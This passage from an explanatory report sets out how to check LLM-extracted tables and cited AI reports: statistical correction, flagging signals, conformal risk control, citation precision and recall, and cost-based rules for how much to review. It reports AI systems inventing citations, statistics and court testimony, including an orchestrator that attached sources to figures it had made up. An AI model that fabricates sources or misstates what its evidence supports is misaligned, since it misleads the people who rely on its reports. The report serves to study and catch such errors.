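If a researcher needs only a total or an average from the table, a random sample can correct that result even though most of the wrong values stay in the table.

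Suppose the researcher wants the average number of participants in the 200 papers, and the LLM's values average 140. The researcher checks 40 randomly chosen papers. The LLM was right in 34 of them, but in the other six it gave the number of people screened instead of the number enrolled, which was 40 too high each time. These errors add up to 240, so the LLM's values are 6 too high on average across the 40 papers. Subtracting 6 from the LLM's average of 140 gives an estimate of 134.

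The general formula is

corrected average = average of all the LLM's values + average of (true value − LLM's value) in the sample

Machine-learning researchers introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976. Researchers in causal inference also arrived at the idea separately, according to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026).

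The corrected average is more precise than an average of the checked papers alone. Suppose the trials' sizes have a standard deviation of 80 participants. An average of the 40 checked papers would then have a margin of error of about 22 participants. The corrected average has a margin of about 4, because its uncertainty depends on how much the LLM's errors vary, and the LLM made no error on most papers. This margin is a rough estimate because the sample contains only six errors.

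If the LLM is very inaccurate, the corrected estimate can be noisier than one based on the checked papers alone. A later version of the method gives the LLM's values a weight that falls towards zero as they become less useful. When the checked papers come from a stratified sample, the researcher also has to weight each paper by how many others it represents, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does with survey respondents.

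The method can fail when the researcher compares groups. Suppose half the papers test treatment A and half test treatment B. The LLM gets all the values for A right, but its values for B are 12 too high on average. Subtracting the overall average error of 6 from both groups leaves the difference between them wrong by 12. Mozer shows that checking more papers does not reduce this bias. The solution is to draw a sample from each group and correct each average separately.

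Checking a sample does not correct the unchecked values. In the example, about 24 of the 160 unchecked papers still have the wrong number of participants, and the sample doesn't show which ones. Zhang and Martinez found the same limit when they gave a statistical model the correct answers for 10% of items. The average error in its estimate of the share of positive items fell from about 12 percentage points to 3 in the settings where the LLM's judgements were at least somewhat informative. The model got no better at telling which of the other items were positive.

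## Can checking be aimed at the fields most likely to be wrong?

Checking the 20% of a table's fields that look most suspicious can find several times as many errors as checking a random 20%, which finds at most about 20% of the errors. A field is suspect if the LLM reported low confidence in it, if two extractions disagree, if it breaks a rule (for example, the parts don't add up to the total), or if a second LLM that has read the source rejects it. These signals tend to miss plausible errors that LLMs make consistently, so a researcher also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged fields.

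### What targeting can gain

Suppose the 10,000-value table has 900 errors (9%) and the signals flag 20% of the fields. If those 2,000 fields contain 75% of the errors, or 675, a researcher who checks them and catches 80% of the errors there will correct 540. That leaves 360 errors and cuts the error rate to 3.6%. This calculation uses the earlier formula for the residual error rate, p × (1 − c × s), with coverage c replaced by f, the share of errors in the flagged fields. Checking a random 20% would leave 7.56% of values wrong, and checking everything would leave 1.8% but take 167 hours instead of 33.

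Flagging might also raise the catch rate, because people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. About one in three flagged fields would be wrong, compared with one in eleven across the table.

The gain depends on f. If the flags are no better than chance, f is 20% and the result is the same as for a random check.

### The LLM's stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is a confidence score that the LLM outputs with each value. Researchers often judge such scores by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct value scores higher than every wrong one.

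How well confidence scores pick out likely errors depends heavily on the model. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) tested confidence scores on fields from shop receipts. The AUROC was 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 0.610 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku used just 13 different confidence values across more than 5,000 fields, so many fields had the same score and could not be ranked against each other.

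*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, found AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74 for two small models reading invoices and advertising order forms. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.692 for GPT-4o on invoices. The probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to each piece of text as it wrote it did about as well (0.705).

The most damaging errors come with high confidence. Jin and colleagues describe a case in which a Gemini model confused an invoice's sender with its recipient and reported 95% confidence in the customer's name. In another of their cases, it mistook a document's print time for its date of issue, with 94% confidence. Kumar suggests that an LLM can have high confidence in the text it is writing even when it is copying digits from an unreadable scan.

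### Disagreement between extractions

A researcher can also run the extraction several times and flag the fields whose values change. Jin and colleagues ran it five times on each document and got AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.73, no better than asking the LLM once for a confidence score. Many of the errors were systematic, so the LLM gave the same wrong value every time. More runs would not help much. Zhang and Martinez estimate that, on their main test set, repeated judgements from one LLM could carry at most as much information as two independent judgements, however many times it was run.

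Comparing answers to two different prompts detects errors better than repeating the same prompt. Kumar had GPT-4o read each invoice with two prompts. One asked for the value of each field in turn, which tends to produce invented values for fields that the invoice lacks. The other asked the model to list the values it could find, which tends to miss inconspicuous ones. Because the two prompts lead to different errors, disagreement between their answers helps identify wrong values. A classifier that relied mainly on whether the answers agreed had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.744 for five runs of the first prompt. The test was small, with 267 fields of which about 70 were wrong, and Kumar works for a company that makes financial software.

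Two different LLMs should disagree more often than two runs of one LLM, but they still share many errors. In the knee-surgery test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro received different grades on only 26 of the 384 fields. Those 26 include 13 of the 56 fields that GPT-5.2 failed to get fully right. Both LLMs got another 15 fields wrong, and comparing their values would also flag any of these where the wrong values differed. Even if all 15 differed, the comparison would find only 28 of the 56 failures, because the researchers counted the other 28 fields, which both LLMs got partly right, as agreements.

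### Why different models make the same mistakes

Errors are correlated when models that are both wrong tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

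Models from the same company had more errors in common, but models from different companies still shared errors. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and size. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

Correlated errors also weaken majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When LLMs disagree about a field, having a person check the source is therefore safer than accepting the majority answer.

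Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often two LLMs make the same mistake when extracting numbers, because a question has only a few wrong options while a number can be wrong in far more ways. But many extraction errors also involve an obvious wrong answer that both LLMs can easily choose, such as the number of people screened instead of the number enrolled.

### Rule checks and outside records

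Software can test every field against simple rules with almost no effort. In the 200-paper table, it could check that the sizes of the treatment groups add up to the total, that an average lies between the lowest and highest values, and that no trial's end date comes before its start date.

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a system that uses LLMs to collect and standardise public data on how batteries age. Its 26 rules require, for example, that times always increase and that a battery's voltage is physically possible for its chemistry. Zhu and colleagues say the physical rules catch mistakes in units and in the sign of the current that ordinary checks of a table's format miss. They do not report how many errors the rules caught.

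Jin and colleagues tested whether dates were valid and whether net amount plus tax equalled the total, but these rules helped little. Most of the wrong values were well formed, and the documents contained no bank account numbers or other codes with built-in check digits.

Comparing a value with an independent record is a stronger test. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese programme that reimburses people for making their homes more energy-efficient. It received about 80,000 applications, averaging eleven documents each. GPT-4o extracted details such as the amount on each invoice, and software compared them with what the applicant had entered on the form. If the invoice showed €1,254 and the applicant had claimed €1,323, the system sent the item to a person. If the amounts matched, it indicated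 to the reviewer that no check was necessary.

In 200 test cases, reviewers could skip about 76% of the field checks. The system's output was accurate 88% of the time, and Marques and colleagues describe most errors as minor or easy to spot. Reviewers became about 20% more productive, though some lost confidence in the tool after false alarms. The method works because the applicant and the LLM are unlikely to independently give the same wrong amount. A researcher with 200 papers could compare some fields, such as the number of participants, with trial registries, but most of the 50 fields have no second record to compare against.

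### A second LLM that reads the source

A second LLM can also review each extracted value against the source. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tested a similar arrangement on data sets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Experts checked 275 pairs from one data set and found that 42.5% of the formulas were wrong. The researchers then had an LLM judge each formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and directed people to the ones it rejected.

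This raised the share of correct formulas to 90% after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of the items. Without guidance, they would have had to review more than 76%. Some of the improvement must have come from the LLM's own corrections, because more than 40% of the items were wrong and people could have corrected at most the 20% they reviewed. The LLM rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas.

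A reviewing LLM may accept a wrong value because it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, which inflated the scores of most of the weaker ones, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

### Combining the signals

Combining these individually weak signals can produce a strong one. Kumar's full system, which also used the legibility of the scan and the position of each value on the page, had an AUROC of 0.928. Jin and colleagues combined 34 measurements, including whether a second LLM agreed and whether the value was where that field normally appears on similar forms, and got AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.997.

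They then measured how many fields the system could accept without review if at most 10% of the accepted fields could be wrong. It could accept 0.1% to 7.0% of fields using stated confidence alone, and 49% to 72% using the combined score with both LLMs. On real invoices, about half of the extracted values were wrong, and the system accepted 49% of the fields. The fields it held back for review therefore contained roughly nine in ten of the errors.

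This result may not carry over to research papers. The strongest measurements relied on forms with recurring layouts, such as invoices from the same supplier, and research papers vary much more. The system also has to learn from documents that people have already checked. Banks have plenty of these, but a researcher with a single set of 200 papers would have to check some of them first.

### Setting a threshold

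A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among fields the system accepts without review (risk) against the share of fields it accepts (coverage). The curve shows how much review a score can avoid at each error rate. In trial monitoring, coverage instead means the share of fields that someone checks.

To draw the curve, the researcher checks a random sample of fields, sorts them by score and calculates the risk at each possible threshold. Suppose they check 400 fields, find 36 errors and get the results below. The last column assumes that people then check every field below the threshold and catch 80% of the errors there.

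| Lowest score accepted | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Risk | Fields to check in the full table | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 400 (100%) | 36 | 9.0% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 0.60 | 360 (90%) | 18 | 5.0% | 1,000 | 5.4% |
| 0.80 | 320 (80%) | 9 | 2.8% | 2,000 | 3.6% |
| 0.95 | 200 (50%) | 2 | 1.0% | 5,000 | 2.2% |
| Check everything | 0 | 0 | None | 10,000 | 1.8% |

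The third row is the earlier case, in which 20% of the fields contain 75% of the errors. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 3,000 checks, or 50 hours, and removes another 140 errors.

In *BatteryLake*, the curators choose the threshold that meets a target error rate with the least review. They set stricter thresholds for fields that identify a battery, such as its chemistry, so people review nearly all of those. Zhu and colleagues calculate the remaining error rate by multiplying the error rate among accepted fields by the share of fields accepted, which assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate is 3.6% among accepted fields and would be 2.25% across all fields.

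A threshold based only on the likelihood of error can also waste effort. In *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors*, Schreiber and Amsterdamer (2026) describe a database with ten records, each stating that the same person founded a different company. If an analyst only wants to know whether this person ever founded a company, and one of the records is almost certainly right, checking the other nine is pointless however doubtful they are. In the 200-paper table, a doubtful value that feeds the main result should be checked before an equally doubtful one that no analysis uses.

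### Conformal risk control

The risk in the table comes from 400 fields, and it may be different in the other 9,600. With 9 errors in 320 accepted fields, the true risk could reasonably be anywhere from 1.5% to 5.3%. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing the threshold that allows for this uncertainty. In the version that Gurram describes, it works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among accepted fields, for example 5%.
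2. Check a random sample of fields against their sources, and record each field's score and whether it was right. These fields are the calibration set.
3. For each possible threshold, count the accepted fields (n) and the errors among them (k), and calculate (k + 1) / (n + 1).
4. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is 5% or less. If there is none, people have to check everything.
5. Accept the new fields that reach the threshold and send the others to a person.

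In the example, the threshold of 0.60 has a measured risk of 5.0%, but the formula gives 19/361 = 5.3%, so it fails. The threshold of 0.80 gives 10/321 = 3.1% and passes. Adding 1 to both counts is like assuming that the next accepted field will be wrong. It also means strict limits need a lot of data. For a limit of 1%, the calibration set must contain at least 99 accepted fields, even if none of them is wrong.

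The method guarantees that the error rate among accepted fields will be at or below the limit on average, over many repetitions of the whole procedure. The guarantee assumes that the new fields and the calibration fields are exchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together and dealt into two piles. A new model, prompt or kind of document breaks this assumption, and so does calibrating on the easiest papers. The guarantee covers the accepted fields as a whole, so the error rate in one column can be far above the limit.

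A guarantee about the average error rate doesn't ensure that a single use of the method will stay within the limit. Gurram tested the method on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts, with a 10% limit on the error rate among accepted fields. He divided the receipts at random into calibration and test halves 40 times. On average, the method accepted 32% of the fields, and 9.6% of those were wrong. But the error rate exceeded 10% in 19 of the 40 divisions, so someone who used the method once would have had a nearly even chance of exceeding the limit.

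Gurram also found two ways to break the guarantee by accident. The first is to treat fields from the same receipt as independent. They tend to be wrong together, which roughly halves the information in the calibration set. The second is to use the same fields to build the score and to set the threshold. When this was done, 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong and the error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of the divisions, although the method appeared to work very well because it accepted 42% of the fields.

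A stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which Jin and colleagues also used, is designed to keep the error rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence. At 90% confidence, Gurram's version accepted 17% of the fields and exceeded the limit in one of the 40 divisions. This version still treated fields from the same receipt as independent. When Gurram counted each receipt as one piece of evidence, the method accepted 6% of fields on average, and in 19 of the 40 divisions it accepted none.

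Automatic scoring had marked about half of the receipt fields as wrong, so a 10% limit on errors was a large improvement. The same limit would not help with a table that starts with 9% of its values wrong, because the table already meets it.

### Why unflagged fields still need a random sample

In the worked case, the 8,000 unflagged fields still contain 225 errors, but the researcher can't know this from checking only the flagged fields. The 540 errors found there could be three quarters of all the errors or only a third.

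A random sample of the unflagged fields shows whether the flags catch most of the errors. If the researcher checks 300 of these fields and finds eight errors (2.7%), about 210 errors probably remain and the flags are working. If the researcher finds 30 (10%), the flags have missed most of the errors. The sample is also the best chance of noticing a systematic error that no signal detects, where the LLM is confident, a second model agrees and the value breaks no rule. In clinical trials, monitors found serious problems at most of the hospitals that had few warning signs.

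The sample has to be large enough to be informative. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) needed reference answers for information from 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. They gave GPT-5 three versions of each answer, one from a person and two from older LLMs, and it chose or wrote a final answer and gave a confidence score. Two experts then reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and 24 chosen at random from the rest.

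The experts confirmed 35 of the 40 least confident answers and all 24 of the random ones. Babaeipour and colleagues conclude that their reference answers are about as accurate as those of two people working independently. But by the zero-error formula, 24 correct answers out of 24 rule out only error rates above about 12%, and the error rate among the least confident answers was 12.5%. The results also don't clearly show that the confidence scores were useful. If the five errors had fallen at random among the 64 reviewed answers, all five would have been in the low-confidence group about 9% of the time.

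Gurram audited a larger sample. Three people independently reviewed 149 of the fields that the method had accepted and found two wrong (1.3%). Automatic scoring had put the error rate near 10%. Gurram attributes the gap to automatic scoring marking some right answers as wrong. However, people overturned only 21% of the errors it had marked, which would still leave about 11 wrong fields among the 149. The reviewers may therefore have missed some errors or judged more leniently.

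Jin and colleagues point out that financial institutions have to check samples of processed items anyway, including items that a system approved automatically. The same checks can supply fresh calibration data as the documents change.

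## How much of a cited AI answer or report must be checked?

Software can check within minutes whether every source cited in an AI-written report exists. Checking whether a source supports a claim can take a person several minutes, so readers of a long report usually have to choose which claims to check. In one 2026 test, between a quarter and three fifths of the citations from leading AI models did not support the claims attached to them. Lawyers have to check every citation, because judges have fined lawyers and removed them from cases for citing invented rulings.

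### From table cells to claims

AI systems often deliver facts in prose instead of tables. A search assistant answers a question in a few paragraphs with links to web pages. A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations.

A cited AI answer or report is harder to check than a table. A table cell holds one value, but a sentence may hold several facts from several sources, so the checker has to work out which citation belongs to which fact.

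Grounding means tying each statement in an AI answer to a source passage that supports it. To test an answer's grounding, a checker first splits it into claims. Suppose a report on intercropping contains this sentence: "A two-year trial in Denmark found that growing peas with barley used land 5% more efficiently than separate fields." It contains at least four claims, about the trial's length, its location, the crops and the size of the gain. If the source describes a three-year trial but supports the rest, the checker can mark one claim wrong and three right.

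For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had LLMs write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used another LLM to split articles into claims. Each claim had to state one fact and name its subject, because nobody can check "it lasted two years" without knowing what "it" is. The LLM extracted at most ten claims per article and left out opinions and vague statements.

The choice of unit changes the result, as it does with fields in a table. If 95% of claims are supported and each sentence makes four unrelated claims, only about 81% of sentences are fully supported.

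The checker then has four questions to answer:

- Does the cited source exist?
- Does it contain the statement?
- Does the statement keep its meaning in context? If the 5% gain appeared only on unfertilised plots, a sentence that leaves this out is misleading even though the number is in the source.
- Does the answer make an important claim without citing anything? Someone who checks a report by following its links will never reach this claim, just as someone who checks a table by looking up its values will never find a missing row.

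Some sentences need no citation, such as one that introduces the next topic.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation.

Suppose a search assistant makes ten claims that need a source. Seven have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Citation precision is 6/7, or 86%, and citation recall is 6/10, or 60%. A reader who opens every link will find one unsupported claim, but three more claims have no citation.

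Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia, on 50 questions. Its citations had 87.6% precision and 64.5% recall, so they were usually right, but about a third of the claims that needed support didn't have it.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls precision "citation accuracy" and also measures "citation thoroughness". To calculate thoroughness, it checks every claim against every source the system listed and finds the share of supporting claim-source pairs that the answer cites. In its worked example, four of seven citations are right, so accuracy is 57%, and the answer cites four of the ten supporting pairs, so thoroughness is 40%. Thoroughness differs from recall because an answer with one good citation for every claim has perfect recall,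 but its thoroughness is below 100% if a second listed source also supports one of the claims.

### How often citations support their claims

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early study of search assistants, found that citations often did not cover the claims, especially in answers to open-ended questions. Systems have changed a lot since then, but later tests still found many unsupported claims.

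Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search assistants and research agents in August 2025. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, all at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on questions that required web research (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026).

| Test | Systems | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* | Search assistants | Recall | 44.3% on essay questions, 58.5% on ordinary search questions with long answers |
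| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 with web search, and five research agents | Precision | 31.4% to 79.1% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading models | Precision | 38.9% to 76.8% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source research agents | Recall | 7.1%, 28.5% and 58.7% |

These rows can't be ranked because the questions, systems and definitions differ. Even a single paper can be inconsistent. *DeepTRACE* gives the accuracy of Google's research agent as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in its text, so a report that quoted either number would pass a check against the paper.

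In the test by Onweller and colleagues, all but one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links worked, and 93.7% of its citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% supported the claim. A reader who opens a link and skims the page will therefore miss most of the problems.

When a citation came at the end of a passage in this test, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so some sentences may have failed because they were checked against a source cited only for the last one. The researchers also counted a claim as a failure if the source contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain, so a claim that failed may still be true.

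Saeed and Razniewski compared articles by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with Wikipedia and found that 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were contradicted and 30.5% could not be settled from the page. Those articles had no citations, so the proportions may differ for cited reports, but the results show that a source can leave many more claims unsupported than it contradicts.

Onweller and colleagues let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as web searches, before writing. With more calls, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Google's research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than its competitors, but a higher share of Perplexity's citations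 were supported.

Newer models than these are available and may cite better, but the newer model did not always do better in this test. Claude Opus 4.5 had 76.8% of its citations supported, compared with 54.2% for Opus 4.6.

### Where the errors enter a report

Many research agents divide the work among several LLMs. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences back through these steps in three such systems.

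LLMs that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another that used a weaker model. In AI-Q, the LLM that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. In the weakest system, the orchestrator often cited a source for a precise statistic it had invented.

In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were claims with no basis in the material the LLM had received. Most of the others were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a citation or giving too few.

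The researchers then tested two remedies on AI-Q. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they gave it passages copied from the web pages instead of another LLM's notes. Each remedy raised recall by about five percentage points, to just under 70%, so almost a third of the claims still lacked support. The standard errors were three to four points, so chance could explain much of the gain.

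### What software can check

The simplest automatic check is whether a link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents and found that 5% to 18% did not work. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. Invented links made up 3% to 13% of all links by this measure, but the archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real.

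When three models used the study's 83-line checking tool to correct their own citations, the share of links confirmed as dead fell below 1% for each model. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites block automated visitors or charge for access, but a person can open those links.

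The next check is whether each quotation appears in the source. If the AI system has to supply the exact words that support each claim, software can search the source for them. Hirsch and colleagues did this before asking an LLM for a judgement, and rejected any passage that was not in the text word for word. The search reliably catches invented quotations, although a real one can fail if the PDF was converted badly. The search can't show whether a quotation supports the claim or keeps its meaning out of context. In two of the research agents, between 4% and 6% of passages copied from a single page had lost context they needed.

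Researchers increasingly use an LLM to judge whether a source supports a claim. The LLM reads both and returns a verdict. Saeed and Razniewski used three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. They told the LLM to choose "refuted" only if the source contained a statement that contradicted the claim, because LLMs tend to treat missing information as contradiction.

To test the judge, GPT-4.1 nano, they had a person review 99 of its verdicts on claims compared with Wikipedia.

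| Judge's verdict | Verdicts reviewed | Person agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33 | 87.9% |
| Insufficient | 33 | 93.9% |
| Refuted | 33 | 81.8% |

Agreement on "refuted" was even lower, at 70%, for claims compared with other websites, but that is based on only ten verdicts. The person saw the judge's verdict before deciding, which probably raised agreement.

The first row matters most to someone using a judge to save work. The person disagreed with the judge on four of the 33 claims it had approved. At that rate, a reader who trusts the judge on 100 approved claims will accept about 12 that the source does not support.

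Other judges agreed with people less often. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, the judge and people chose the same label, out of six, for 76% of 50 sentences. Kappa was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people working separately reached 0.71, so part of the disagreement reflects how hard the task is. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their judge and people on 100 checks. They still needed an LLM because the study involved about 80,000 comparisons.

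LLM judges can do better when they reason before answering. In the maths test by Zhu and colleagues, LLMs that judged bare answers immediately had almost no agreement with students (a kappa of 0.065), while LLMs that reasoned first reached a kappa of 0.48.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up and nobody had checked (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

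Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has identified 2,334 legal cases involving material invented by AI (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so it misses inventions that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

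The penalties vary widely:

- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
- A judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).
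- A judge in Delaware sanctioned two lawyers $3,000 over false citations. A third lawyer had received the brief at the last minute and escaped a fine, but the judge found that he too had broken the rules of professional conduct (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. In one, a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI system had invented.

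Such cases are becoming less common. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Checking that a case exists is easy. Free Law Project, the American non-profit Hicks writes for, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. But the software doesn't check whether a real case supports the lawyer's point, so Hicks advises reading the case carefully. A case may also support the point but have since been overturned, and finding that out takes another tool.

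AI can invent evidence as well as citations. The New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Only checking the testimony against the trial record would have revealed this.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee. His filing contained invented quotations attributed to real cases. After learning of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

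### Which claims to read against their sources

The work needed for a full check depends on the kind of check. In the *DeepTRACE* tests, GPT-5's research agent wrote about 142 statements per report, with about 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations. Software can test 200 links in minutes. If it fails to classify 10% to 20% of them, a person must open those 20 to 40 links.

Checking meaning takes far longer. Reviewers for Hirsch and colleagues needed about ten minutes per sentence and earned $35 an hour. At that rate, checking all 142 statements would take one person about 24 hours and cost about $830. The reviewers' task was harder than most, because they had to search everything an LLM had received and choose among six labels. At three minutes per statement, the check would still take seven hours.

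A reader who can't spend that long should start with the claims that would change a decision if they were wrong, whether or not they have citations. Finding the uncited claims requires reading the report itself, not just following its links. Precise statistics and sentences that combine several sources also deserve priority, because research agents made mistakes there. An LLM judge can suggest further claims to check, although its signals miss the same kinds of errors as those for tables.

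A reader can judge how far to trust the remaining claims by checking a random sample, but in a short document the sample has to include a large share of the claims. To be 95% confident that fewer than eight of 142 claims are unsupported, a reader would have to check 44 at random and find support for all of them. Since leading models failed on at least a fifth of their citations in the 2026 test, most samples that size would turn up several failures. The reader would then have to check the rest or stop relying on the report.

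## How can the amount of checking be set for a particular job?

A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. That loss depends on the error rate, the share of errors the checker catches and the cost of an error that gets through. For many jobs, the cheapest plan is to check every critical field and every suspicious one, plus a small random sample of the rest. Checking everything is better when errors are very common or expensive, or when few of them are in the suspicious fields.

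### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a field is wrong, s the catch rate, L the cost of an uncaught error and k the cost of a check. Checking the field pays if

p × s × L > k

Suppose 5% of fields are wrong, the checker catches 80% of errors, and checking a field takes three minutes at $40 an hour, or $2. Each check prevents 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 errors on average, so checking pays if an uncaught error costs more than $2 / 0.04 = $50. If only 0.5% of fields are wrong, the threshold rises to $500.

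*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) says a person should review a field if the probability that it is right is below 1 − e − k/L, where e is the chance that the field is still wrong after the review. With L at $50 and e at 1%, the threshold is 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 95%, the same break-even point as above. L differs widely between fields. Misreading 1,250.00 on an invoice as 12,500.00 barely changes the text, but the customer could pay ten times too much.

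Checkers also change some correct values to wrong ones. If they do this to 1% of correct values, each check in the example prevents 0.04 errors and adds 0.0095, and the break-even cost of an error rises from $50 to $66. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that replacing a model's answers with a reviewer's improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time would make a column less accurate if the LLM was right 99% of the time.

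A similar rule applies to paying for a better check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a model in which a stronger check is worth its extra cost if that cost is no more than the loss from an error, times the probability of an error, times the extra share of errors the check catches. Having a second person check each field might raise the combined catch rate from 80% to 96%. If 5% of fields contain errors, paying $2 more per field for this is worthwhile when an error costs at least $2 / (0.05 × 0.16) = $250. The 96% assumes that the two people miss errors independently, and Anand and Singh warn that their results don't extend to correlated failures.

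If the budget is fixed, the researcher can rank fields by p × s × L / k and check from the top until the money runs out. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. The ranking counted how likely, how serious and how fixable each error was. With capacity to review 144 answers, both this ranking and one based on likelihood alone selected almost nothing but wrong answers. But the evidence could correct about 102 of the errors selected by the fuller ranking, compared with about 43 of those selected by likelihood alone.

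Park and colleagues set the scores for seriousness and fixability themselves, and no people reviewed the answers. The fuller ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In one run, it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because such errors are hard to correct. A researcher who uses this method for a table should therefore reserve some checking for important fields that are hard to correct.

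### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming concluded that a factory should usually inspect either every part it buys or none of them. The choice depends on a break-even rate, which is the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of bad parts is above that rate, the factory should inspect them all.

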